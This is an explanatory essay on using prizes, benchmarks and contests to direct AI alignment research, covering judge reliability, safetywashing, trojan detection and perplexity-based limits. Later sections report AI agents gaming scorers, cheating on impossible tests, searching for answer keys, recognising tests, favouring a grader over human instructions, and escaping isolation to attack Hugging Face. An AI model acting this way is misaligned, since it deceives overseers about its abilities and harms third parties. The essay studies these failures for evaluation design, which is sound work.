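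Through luck or good judgment, the judges avoided paying $100,000 for a trend that soon reversed. The tasks were still useful because they showed that researchers could not safely assume a downward trend would continue in the next model. A prize for a finding about current models has to allow for the finding becoming outdated. An organiser could hold back part of the money until someone has repeated the test on the next generation.

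The backdoor puzzle from Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel needed even less judgement. The organisers had planted the triggers themselves, so they didn't have to decide whether an answer was insightful. Two of the puzzle's models went unsolved.

The AI Alignment Awards returned to rewarding written ideas in late 2022. They offered prizes of up to $100,000 for ideas on how to stop a system from pursuing the wrong goal in situations unlike its training, and on how to build a system that lets people shut it down.

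Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, ran a contest further removed from technical research in 2023. Its AI Worldviews Contest invited challenges to its own beliefs about AI. It gave two first prizes of $50,000 each, one for an argument that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. But it gave its largest award, $75,000, outside the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk. Open Philanthropy considered the tournament the best recent challenge to its views, and had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research. The open call evidently did not attract all the work that Open Philanthropy wanted to reward.

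### How often experts agree

Most of these prizes relied on a few people who know the field. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well such people agree. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety experiments and recruited ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

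When two researchers independently compared the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, versus the 50% expected by chance.

Discussion alone did not help, since agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 49% afterwards. But agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only the 65 of 353 comparisons in which a researcher had discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence. It was higher still when the confident researcher's two scores differed by at least two points. They used such cases to build a benchmark of 92 pairs, and they estimate that a researcher would match the chosen answer 77% of the time. A stricter method gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

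The 77% agreement covers only the clear cases. A prize jury can't set aside entries it feels unsure about, so its members may agree less often. However, one model wrote all the proposals, and the 53% comes from comparing proposals that answered the same question. Real entries probably vary more in quality, which would make the worst ones easier to reject. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, as a reader calculated in the discussion of *TASTE*. An expert who spent a day on each might be more reliable, but few experts have the time.

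Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. An organiser can address both by asking judges to summarise each entry before scoring it and by giving them a short list of related papers. More often, the researchers had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave (23%), or weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently (21%), and more careful reading would not settle those disagreements.

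### Whether an AI model can judge

Delaney suggests that a funder who offers a prize today might later have capable AI systems to help judge it, which would save experts' time. Current models do not seem good enough yet. The best model in the TASTE experiment, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs when allowed to reason at length, and on 48% with little reasoning. Other leading models did no better than guessing. On a test this small, guessing has a standard error of about five percentage points, so 60% is only narrowly better than chance.

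Models had some biases that would be a problem in judging. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question neatly, even when instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, although they could test this on only 18 pairs. Entrants who knew that a model would judge them could exploit this by repeating the organiser's question in every section.

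A reader objected that the comparison was unfair because the people had discussed their judgements and the models had not. One of the researchers replied that reasoning models should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a staged discussion. But he accepted that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their judgements. Letting several models debate might raise their scores.

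Models do much better at choosing experiments when they can see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model decided which experiments to run, a separate program carried them out, and the model could then try something else. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The two tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that a model in TasteVal can drop an idea after seeing it score badly, while a judge reading a proposal gets no such feedback.

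For now, an organiser could use a model to assist the jury. The model could point out earlier work that a judge may have missed, or check whether a judge's summary matches the entry. If the model also ranks entries, the organiser should at least show it every pair in both orders.

### What disagreement does to a large prize

Suppose a funder offers $100,000 for the best proposal and the jury has narrowed the field to two, one of which is better. Each judge independently picks the better one with probability *a*. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If they agree 53% of the time, as the researchers working alone did, then *a* is about 0.62.

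A single judge would then give the whole $100,000 to the worse proposal 38% of the time, and a majority of three judges would do so 32% of the time. Reducing this to 10% would take about 27 judges, nearly three times as many as Baig and colleagues recruited.

Better judges help much more than additional ones. If two judges agree 68% of the time, each picks the better proposal 80% of the time (*a* = 0.8), and a majority of three such judges picks it about 90% of the time. But researchers reached 68% agreement only on the comparisons they felt strongly about, which were fewer than one in five. For many pairs of finalists, a jury might have no confident members.

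The calculation also assumes that judges make independent mistakes. Judges who all trained in the same place and expect the same techniques to work may agree and still be wrong, so an organiser should not choose judges simply because they agree. For some pairs of proposals, there may also be no fact about which is better, only different views on what matters most.

Unreliable judging also weakens the incentive to do good work. In the example with one judge, the better entrant wins $62,000 on average and the other $38,000, so being better is worth only $24,000. An entrant might gain more by studying the judge's opinions. Delaney also warns that people can work on looking good to a panel instead of on being good.

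Now suppose the funder holds 20 contests worth $5,000 each, and the same two people enter new work in each. The better researcher still earns $62,000 on average, but the typical deviation from that average falls from about $49,000 to about $11,000, which would make it easier to plan a year around the income. The deviation falls this far only if the judges' mistakes vary between contests, so the organiser should change some judges each time.

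### Choosing a format

A large prize still has the clear advantage of attracting attention. ARC advertised $50,000 and the Inverse Scaling Prize $100,000. Both reserved the top prize for an exceptional entry, and neither received one. This is a cheap way to get attention, and it is fair as long as the organiser says in advance that it may not pay the full amount. If an organiser does this every year, people will probably stop believing the advertised figure.

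Small prizes for every entry above a fixed standard are easier to judge well because the judges don't have to rank the winners. ARC asked whether a proposal needed a new counterexample, and two people can agree on that even if they disagree about which of two good proposals is more important. But someone has to define the standard. ARC could do so because it had already spent a long time looking for solutions and recording why they failed. A funder without that preparation would end up asking for good ideas in general, as the AI Alignment Prize did.

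Paying for partial results suits alignment research because most results in the field are partial. A new counterexample can be as useful as a new proposal, and ARC paid for both. But it did not pay separately for each of a person's entries, which discouraged people from splitting one idea into several entries.

Some organisers reward finished work without having promised a prize. ARC, for example, gave four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had made before the contest. Such awards let judges see whether an idea has held up, and nobody has to write an entry. But an unexpected award can't fund or motivate the work, at least until people believe more will follow.

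Deciding who deserves the money can also be hard. One of the four winners, writing under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea without reading an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He calculated Viteri's share with the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. The winner's chance of having the idea was 0.5 alone and 1 with Viteri's comment, while the comment alone was worth 0. Viteri therefore adds 0 if he comes first and 0.5 if he comes second, an average of 0.25. The winner asked ARC to pass on 25% of his prize and believed that it had. Few winners will volunteer to do this, so an organiser who wants people to share early ideas should ask every entrant whose work they built on.

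A reader of the AI Alignment Prize's final announcement suggested splitting its two jobs between separate prizes. One would honour the best work in the field, regardless of who funded it. The other would run continuously and pay for any work above a set standard, minus any salary or grant the author had already received for it. Delaney similarly suggests limiting some prizes to people outside the leading AI companies, because cash is more likely to motivate them. For the honorary prize, Austin proposed that a trusted panel choose a winner each year, with prestige as the main reward. Another reader, Chris Leong, replied that money can help create that prestige.

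Delaney also asks who should fund the prizes. Many of the people who could now do so work at AI companies, and some researchers may not want to take their money. He thinks independent judges and clear criteria would reduce this problem but not remove it. Clear criteria matter more here than in a race, because a panel that can't explain its choice will appear to have favored its friends.

Reading the entries is likely to be the largest burden that organisers overlook. If two people had each spent two hours on every one of ARC's 197 proposals, the judging would have taken 788 hours. One alignment essay contest planned to save its senior judges' time by having about ten students grade every essay without seeing the author's name. Only essays that scored at least 85 would go to a panel of about five senior researchers. This is a sensible way to remove hopeless entries, but the students could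 easily score an unusual idea below a tidy one. The organiser could send the senior judges a random sample of rejected essays and lower the cut-off if they find good ones.

A funder with $200,000 might set aside $100,000 for twenty prizes of $5,000, spread over two years and awarded to any entry that meets a published standard. Another $40,000 would pay for 400 hours of judging at $100 an hour. Two years after that, the remaining $60,000 would go to three pieces of work, chosen by different judges from past entries and nominations. The funder should announce all these dates at the start, so that someone whose idea needs six months of work can count on the prize still being there.

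## Using benchmarks to direct alignment research

A benchmark is a competition without a closing date. Researchers can keep trying to beat it for as long as they care about the score, whereas a prize for alignment research ends when the judges pay the winners. A benchmark is also usually cheap to run, because a program can do the scoring and entrants compete for publicity and publications rather than prize money.

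Advocates of safety benchmarks argue that benchmarks let researchers compare methods numerically, as most of machine learning already does, and that too few will exist unless someone deliberately supports them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) adds that benchmarks give policymakers information about what models can do. But competing for a score makes it less informative, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

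Partnership on AI's *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* describes an early safety benchmark. A program has to reach a goal in a fragile simulated world while disturbing as little else as possible, just as a household robot should fetch coffee without stepping on the cat. Software generates the levels, so the organiser can keep supplying new ones. People can also play them, so programs' scores can be compared with human scores.

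### SafeBench

Building a good benchmark takes a lot of work, and most of the benefit goes to other people. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, therefore held SafeBench, a contest that offered prizes for new safety benchmarks, funded by Schmidt Sciences. Entrants had eleven months, until February 2025. The contest drew nearly 100 submissions, according to *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, an issue of the center's newsletter. Three won $50,000 each and five won $20,000 each. Judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily people could evaluate the results.

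The first prizes went to Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises; AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey instructions planted in the data they read; and BackdoorLLM, which compares ways of planting backdoors. One of the second prizes went to Poser, a collection of 324 pairs of models. In each pair, one model is deceptively misaligned, and researchers have to identify it using only the models' internal workings.

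SafeBench paid slightly less for its eight winning benchmarks than ARC paid for written proposals on eliciting latent knowledge. Other researchers can reuse all eight benchmarks, since their code and data are public. But at least three of them measure abilities that people could misuse, such as exploiting flaws in websites. A high score on those is a warning sign, so developers should not compete for the top score.

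There is some evidence that people used the winning benchmarks. When the Center for AI Safety announced the results, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already tested models on one of them, Cybench. It is less clear how much any of the eight winners matters now. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, assembled benchmarks for ten alignment failures and included none of the eight, even for prompt injection, which AgentDojo covers. They needed tests suited to small models, so this is weak evidence that researchers have stopped using the winners.

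### A calibration score that mostly measures accuracy

A benchmark can be popular, public and easy to score but still have poor construct validity. One example involves calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, about 70 are correct. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know which answers to check.

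The Brier score is a common measure. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better.

Suppose a cautious model gets 60% of its answers right and always states 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. An overconfident model gets 90% right but always states 99% confidence. Its score is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99², or about 0.10. Lower Brier scores are better, so the overconfident model wins on a "calibration" leaderboard that uses them, although it is wrong ten times as often as its stated confidence implies.

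If *p* is the share of right answers and *c* is the stated confidence, the score equals (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term measures calibration. The second, which depends on accuracy alone, makes up all of the cautious model's score and more than nine-tenths of the other model's. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between language models' Brier scores and their accuracy. A measure based only on the first term had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

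The Brier score works for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, since the model's accuracy barely changes. It misleads people who use it to compare different models, because a company can improve its score by training a more accurate model and then announce progress on safety.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", and they tried to find out how many safety benchmarks make it possible. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general abilities such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. After putting the tests on the same scale, they calculated the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. They used this combination, which captured 70.8% of the variation between models, as each model's capability score.

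They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, this is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the last two, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%.

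In these results, a higher safety score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
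| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the attacks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability or training compute. Ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with capability at least that strongly. Scores on some other safety benchmarks fell as capability rose. More capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon, so developers could not expect those problems to disappear as models improved.

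These correlations don't show why a score rises. Companies that train the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case some of the improvement is real safety work. Small correlations are also uncertain with only 26 models. Correlations between two unrelated rankings of that many models would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the 33.2% for Discrim-Eval could be due to chance. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero.

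A property that improves with scale can still need attention. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist in larger models, which is reasonable for dividing up a research budget. But a score can rise steadily and still be too low when people start relying on the model. A hospital using a model would care about its remaining false statements even if the next version will make fewer.

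Researchers could avoid much of the problem by comparing safety methods only on the same starting model. Ren and colleagues doubt that this norm would survive once a benchmark became popular. They report that Google DeepMind used results on a bias test's unambiguous questions as a safety metric, even though the test's designers had included those questions as a comparison.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that benchmarks for the same ability should broadly agree with one another, and agree less with benchmarks for other things. If two tests of deception rank the same models in very different orders, at least one is probably measuring something other than deception.

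### How well benchmark designers check their work

Many designers never make these checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Contested definitions were common among alignment benchmarks, which often measure things like "harmlessness". Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

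The choice of questions was often weak too. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% included questions chosen because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because students take it without a calculator. A model could do well on it and still struggle with larger numbers.

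The review counts missing precautions but doesn't show that a benchmark led anyone to a wrong conclusion. When two of its experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The review covered conference papers, so it may have missed tests that AI companies publish themselves.

### Detecting planted trojans

"Trojan" is another name for a backdoor like the ones in Jane Street's puzzle. As in that puzzle, the organiser of a trojan-detection contest knows the right answers.

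IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, held repeated rounds of such a contest in its TrojAI programme. Entrants wrote detectors that estimated the probability that a model contained a trojan. NIST ran the detectors on models the entrants had not seen. The score was the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. A detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69. The programme's target was half that, which a detector could reach by always assigning 71% to the correct answer.

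The organisers also gave entrants practice models made in the same way as the test models, so a detector could learn the side effects of one method of planting trojans. Later rounds used new kinds of model and trigger, but entrants could retrain their detectors on new practice models each time. A good score was evidence that a detector could find familiar trojans, but much weaker evidence that it could find one that an attacker had planted by a new method.

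In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers planted triggers in language models, told entrants what text each trigger produced, and asked them to find the triggers. Entrants were good at finding inputs that produced the right text, but the best entries scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the original triggers, about the same as randomly chosen sentences of a similar kind. If the organisers had reported only whether entrants' inputs produced the right text, the problem would have looked nearly solved. Yet a defender who blocked those inputs would have left most of the planted triggers working.

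### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic had a similar problem with one of its safety tests. In the test, a model working as an agent in a fictional company has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. It might learn that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In other versions, it has an opportunity to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

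In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in situations similar to those in a test of misbehaviour. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and almost three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%. However, separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, found no such improvement.

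Kutasov and colleagues' next set of examples looked much less like the test. In each one, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on these examples matched the best result on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour on the test rose to 19%.

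Anthropic had already released a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had trained on cases like the test. The model hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained more broadly. Kutasov and colleagues warn that narrow training can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without removing much of it. They consider narrow training reasonable for a narrow problem, such as a single jailbreak.

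Anthropic ran both the training and the audits, so an outside replication would help. The broad training also doesn't fully protect the test, because Anthropic's researchers compared many training datasets by their results on it. If they keep selecting datasets this way, they may eventually favour methods that suit this test in particular.

### Optimising several measures at once

Chen and colleagues tried to improve scores directly and got more encouraging results. They ran five Claude Opus 4.8 agents in parallel on each alignment failure. Each agent proposed a way to train a small model, trained it for about half an hour, received the model's scores and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

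Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed, which is (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) for a model that scored *b* before training and *s* afterwards. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, its geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.01)^(1/3), or about 19%, while an ordinary average would be 54%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. HuroCup used simple totals, which did not penalize uneven results in this way.

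The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a stand-in for what the user wants. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to open-ended conversations in which another AI model invented new scenarios. Chen and colleagues found that the results did not generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark.

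This fits with Anthropic's experience, where training on one type of scenario fixed little else. A narrow trick is less likely to pass several dissimilar tests. But some of the hidden tests in Chen and colleagues' study were more demanding than others. For prompt injection, the hidden benchmark switched to agents using tools, while for power seeking it only used other games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising.

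They always compared a trained model with its own starting point, so nobody could raise a safety score by using a bigger model. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, but this check was fairly loose. Instruction-following got worse for all ten failures, and fell by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. With only 200 test prompts, the check could miss a fall of up to about 11 to 13 points. Some of the safety gains may therefore have come with a noticeable loss of usefulness.

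The winning scores are also somewhat inflated, because each was typically the highest of about 150 noisy results. A few agents cheated, but none of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating. The open-ended conversations are better evidence because nobody used them to choose a method.

Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too recent for anyone to have made a benchmark for them. Automated researchers have no score to improve when they work on these failures. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing research over to AI agents could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. A good set of benchmarks can direct research towards failures that people already know how to recognise, but a perfect score on all of them would provide little evidence about other failures.

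### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using a benchmark to decide when AI developers should stop making their models more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word fragment. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely fragments.

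The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures this loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, on private code the model has not seen. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not pass a first limit until they could monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard.

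Perplexity has some advantages over the benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' study. It is meant to follow general capability, so a strong correlation with capability would be welcome. The code is hidden, so it is hard to memorise. OpenAI has also tracked perplexity since at least 2019, while many question sets become too easy within a few years.

Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He pointed out that each company tests its models on its own code, so their figures are not comparable. The measure also does not capture what a model gains after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Kaplan argued that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. He thought this might be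 more dangerous.

Companies could also game the measure. Entrants in most competitions want to look better than they are, but a company approaching a limit would want its model to look worse. It might leave some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later, or switch to test code that is harder to predict. An outside examiner could prevent the switch, and make the figures comparable, by giving every company's model the same secret test. To catch code being taught later, the examiner would also need to know about the rest of the training. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's essays propose no outside verification. Kaplan, by contrast, suggested placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

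Perplexity is probably useful as one of several published indicators. But if it were the only trigger for a limit that could cost a company billions of dollars, developers would have a strong reason to distort it.

### Retiring or renewing a benchmark

Suppose the imagined email contest becomes a permanent benchmark of 200 attacks, and an assistant's score is the share it resists. The organiser will eventually have to replace some of the attacks, and could do so as follows.

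1. Decide before the launch when the benchmark will be too easy. Chen and colleagues rejected benchmarks on which the untrained model already scored 90% or more. The organiser could start preparing a replacement when the best assistants reach that level. With 200 attacks, the difference between 97% and 98% is only two attacks, so the ranking at the top will mean little.
2. Recalculate every year how closely the scores follow general ability, using current models. Compare the ranking with at least one other prompt-injection benchmark, and investigate if they disagree.
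3. Ask developers whether they trained on the attacks or on similar ones. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions hidden. If an assistant resists 95% of the public attacks but only 75% of equally difficult hidden ones, the public set has probably leaked into its training or become a target.
4. Pay for a separate audit that nobody uses for training or for choosing methods. If benchmark scores improve for a year and the audit results don't, stop presenting the scores as evidence of safety, even if they are still far from 90%.
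5. Get replacement attacks from new people and settings. A program can produce thousands of variations cheaply, but they may all share the weaknesses of the program that wrote them.
6. Test the same assistants on the old and new versions for at least one round, and publish both results. Otherwise, readers will not know whether a lower score came from a worse assistant or a harder test.
7. Keep the old version as a minimum check after taking down its leaderboard. Passing it will no longer mean much, but an assistant that fails attacks its competitors learned to resist years ago still has a problem.

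## When AI systems are the entrants

An AI agent can look for a weakness in the scoring during the run itself, and may find one its developer never thought of. The robots in DARPA's races and RoboCup did only what their builders had designed. Carnegie Mellon's editors reworked the route and RoboCup teams built clever ball-handling devices, but no robot in DARPA's races tried to change its own score. AI has also made written entries so easy to produce that a contest can receive far more than people can judge.

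### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. An agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret flag as proof. For an attempt to succeed, *ExploitGym* (2026) requires both a correct flag and a ruling from an AI judge, based on the agent's log, that the agent used the specified weakness.

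OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Two METR staff and a scientist from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 logs.

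The agents were apparently more interested in the scoring than in the answers. They had already worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking into anything. But they had also found the ExploitGym paper, and in their written reasoning they assumed that a judge would read their logs and reject a flag obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how this judge worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 mentioned wanting information about the scorer or access to it. About 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' logs. These counts are rough, because an AI model sorted the motives and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail.

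OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the test had no judge and checked only the flag. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, and the attack did not improve any agent's score.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct flag for 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. METR and Redwood Research cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken through the specified weakness, though the benchmark's designers did not intend this. If the lower figure is right, about 270 tasks could not be solved as intended, yet models had produced correct flags for all but 198. They had presumably solved about 70 tasks in another way, which a scorer that checked only flags would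 not have detected.

A robot that can't turn a valve runs out of time on that task, but some of these agents had budgets that let them run for days, and they spent the time looking for other ways to pass.

The agents had been told to use only the specified weakness, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, so ambiguous instructions explain little of this behavior. A few refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. The investigators found no case of an agent alerting a person.

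Training that rewards passing tests is a better explanation. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and scoring code became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them. It also thinks the messaging grew out of teaching models to work in teams. When agents tried to conceal something, they were nearly always trying to get past automated checks, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs of hiding from people. This looks more like an extreme effort to pass a test than hostility towards anyone. The distinction made little difference to the victim, Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials.

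The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the logs, although it was one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. The number of agents involved is therefore better established than their motives.

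### How often agents cheat

An organiser can identify cheating without determining whether the model meant to cheat. NIST counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, because it makes the score misleading and makes a model that kept to the rules look worse by comparison.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat on programming tasks that they cannot pass honestly. They took existing tasks and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written specification. For example, if the specification implied that a function should return 2, the test might require 3. They told models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any model that passed had cheated. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted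 each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9% of the time.

They then varied the instructions, using tasks with contradictory tests:

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter wording, such as "stop" if a test is wrong | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter wording | GPT-5, software projects | 66% | 54% |
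| A way to report a fault and end the task | GPT-5, software projects | 54% | 9% |
| A way to report a fault and end the task | o3, software projects | 49% | 12% |

Most of GPT-5's cheating on the short problems may have come from misunderstanding what the testers wanted. That explanation is much less plausible for the software projects, where it still cheated more than half the time under the strict wording. The way out greatly reduced GPT-5's cheating on those projects, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

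Being stuck also mattered in *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents. Leading models nearly always refused when its designers directly asked them to attack the scoring system, but seven of eight runs broke the rules when the designers withheld an access key that the task required. Eight runs are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but a model's refusal to cheat on request is clearly weak evidence about what it will do under pressure.

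On ordinary tasks, cheating rates vary widely. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks but in every run of one AI research task, possibly because the model could see that task's scoring code. Telling the model not to cheat did little good. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for different wordings of the instructions. The model cheated 80% of the time both under the original instructions and when told not to cheat, and 95% of the time when told to use only methods the designer probably intended.

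By 2026 cheating accounted for a noticeable share of apparent successes. METR (2026) put the share at 16% or more on tasks that take people at least eight hours. Rogero also describes the software company Cursor's audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark. An AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Both figures are percentages of successes, so they can't be compared directly with those from *ImpossibleBench*, which are percentages of impossible tasks.

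UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it tested tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend by capability. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some called it permitted, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI agent that recognises a benchmark can look for the answers. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark a question came from and then searched online for the answer key. Rogero counts two runs in which it recovered the key and sixteen in which it tried and failed.

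Models may also adjust their behaviour to what they have learned about the grader. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, gave o3 extra training on what users, developers and an automatic grader each supposedly preferred, then tested it on cases where the grader's preferences conflicted with human instructions. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went further and spent days trying to satisfy a judge they had only read about.

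A model that recognises safety tests could look safer than it is. Suppose it recognises 80% of the test scenarios and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. The measured misbehaviour rate will be 1%, while the rate with users, who give the model no sign of a test, will be 5%. This need not involve deception, since a model may reasonably treat a fictional company differently from a real one, but the organiser's estimate will still be too low.

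One way to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is to run each scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible, and compare the results. This roughly doubles the computing required, and realistic scenarios take a lot of work to write. Searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test takes less work but could miss many cases. UK AISI found that models often cheated without any reasoning about it, so they could presumably recognise a test without mentioning it.

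### Entries that cost almost nothing

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, shows what cheap writing does to the people who have to read it. It receives tens of thousands of papers a month, and in October 2026 it began limiting each submitter to two.

Checking 40,000 papers a month at ten minutes each would take about 6,700 hours, enough work for 42 full-time staff. arXiv relies on volunteer moderators. The limit on how much each person submits can only partly help them, because AI also lets more people submit papers.

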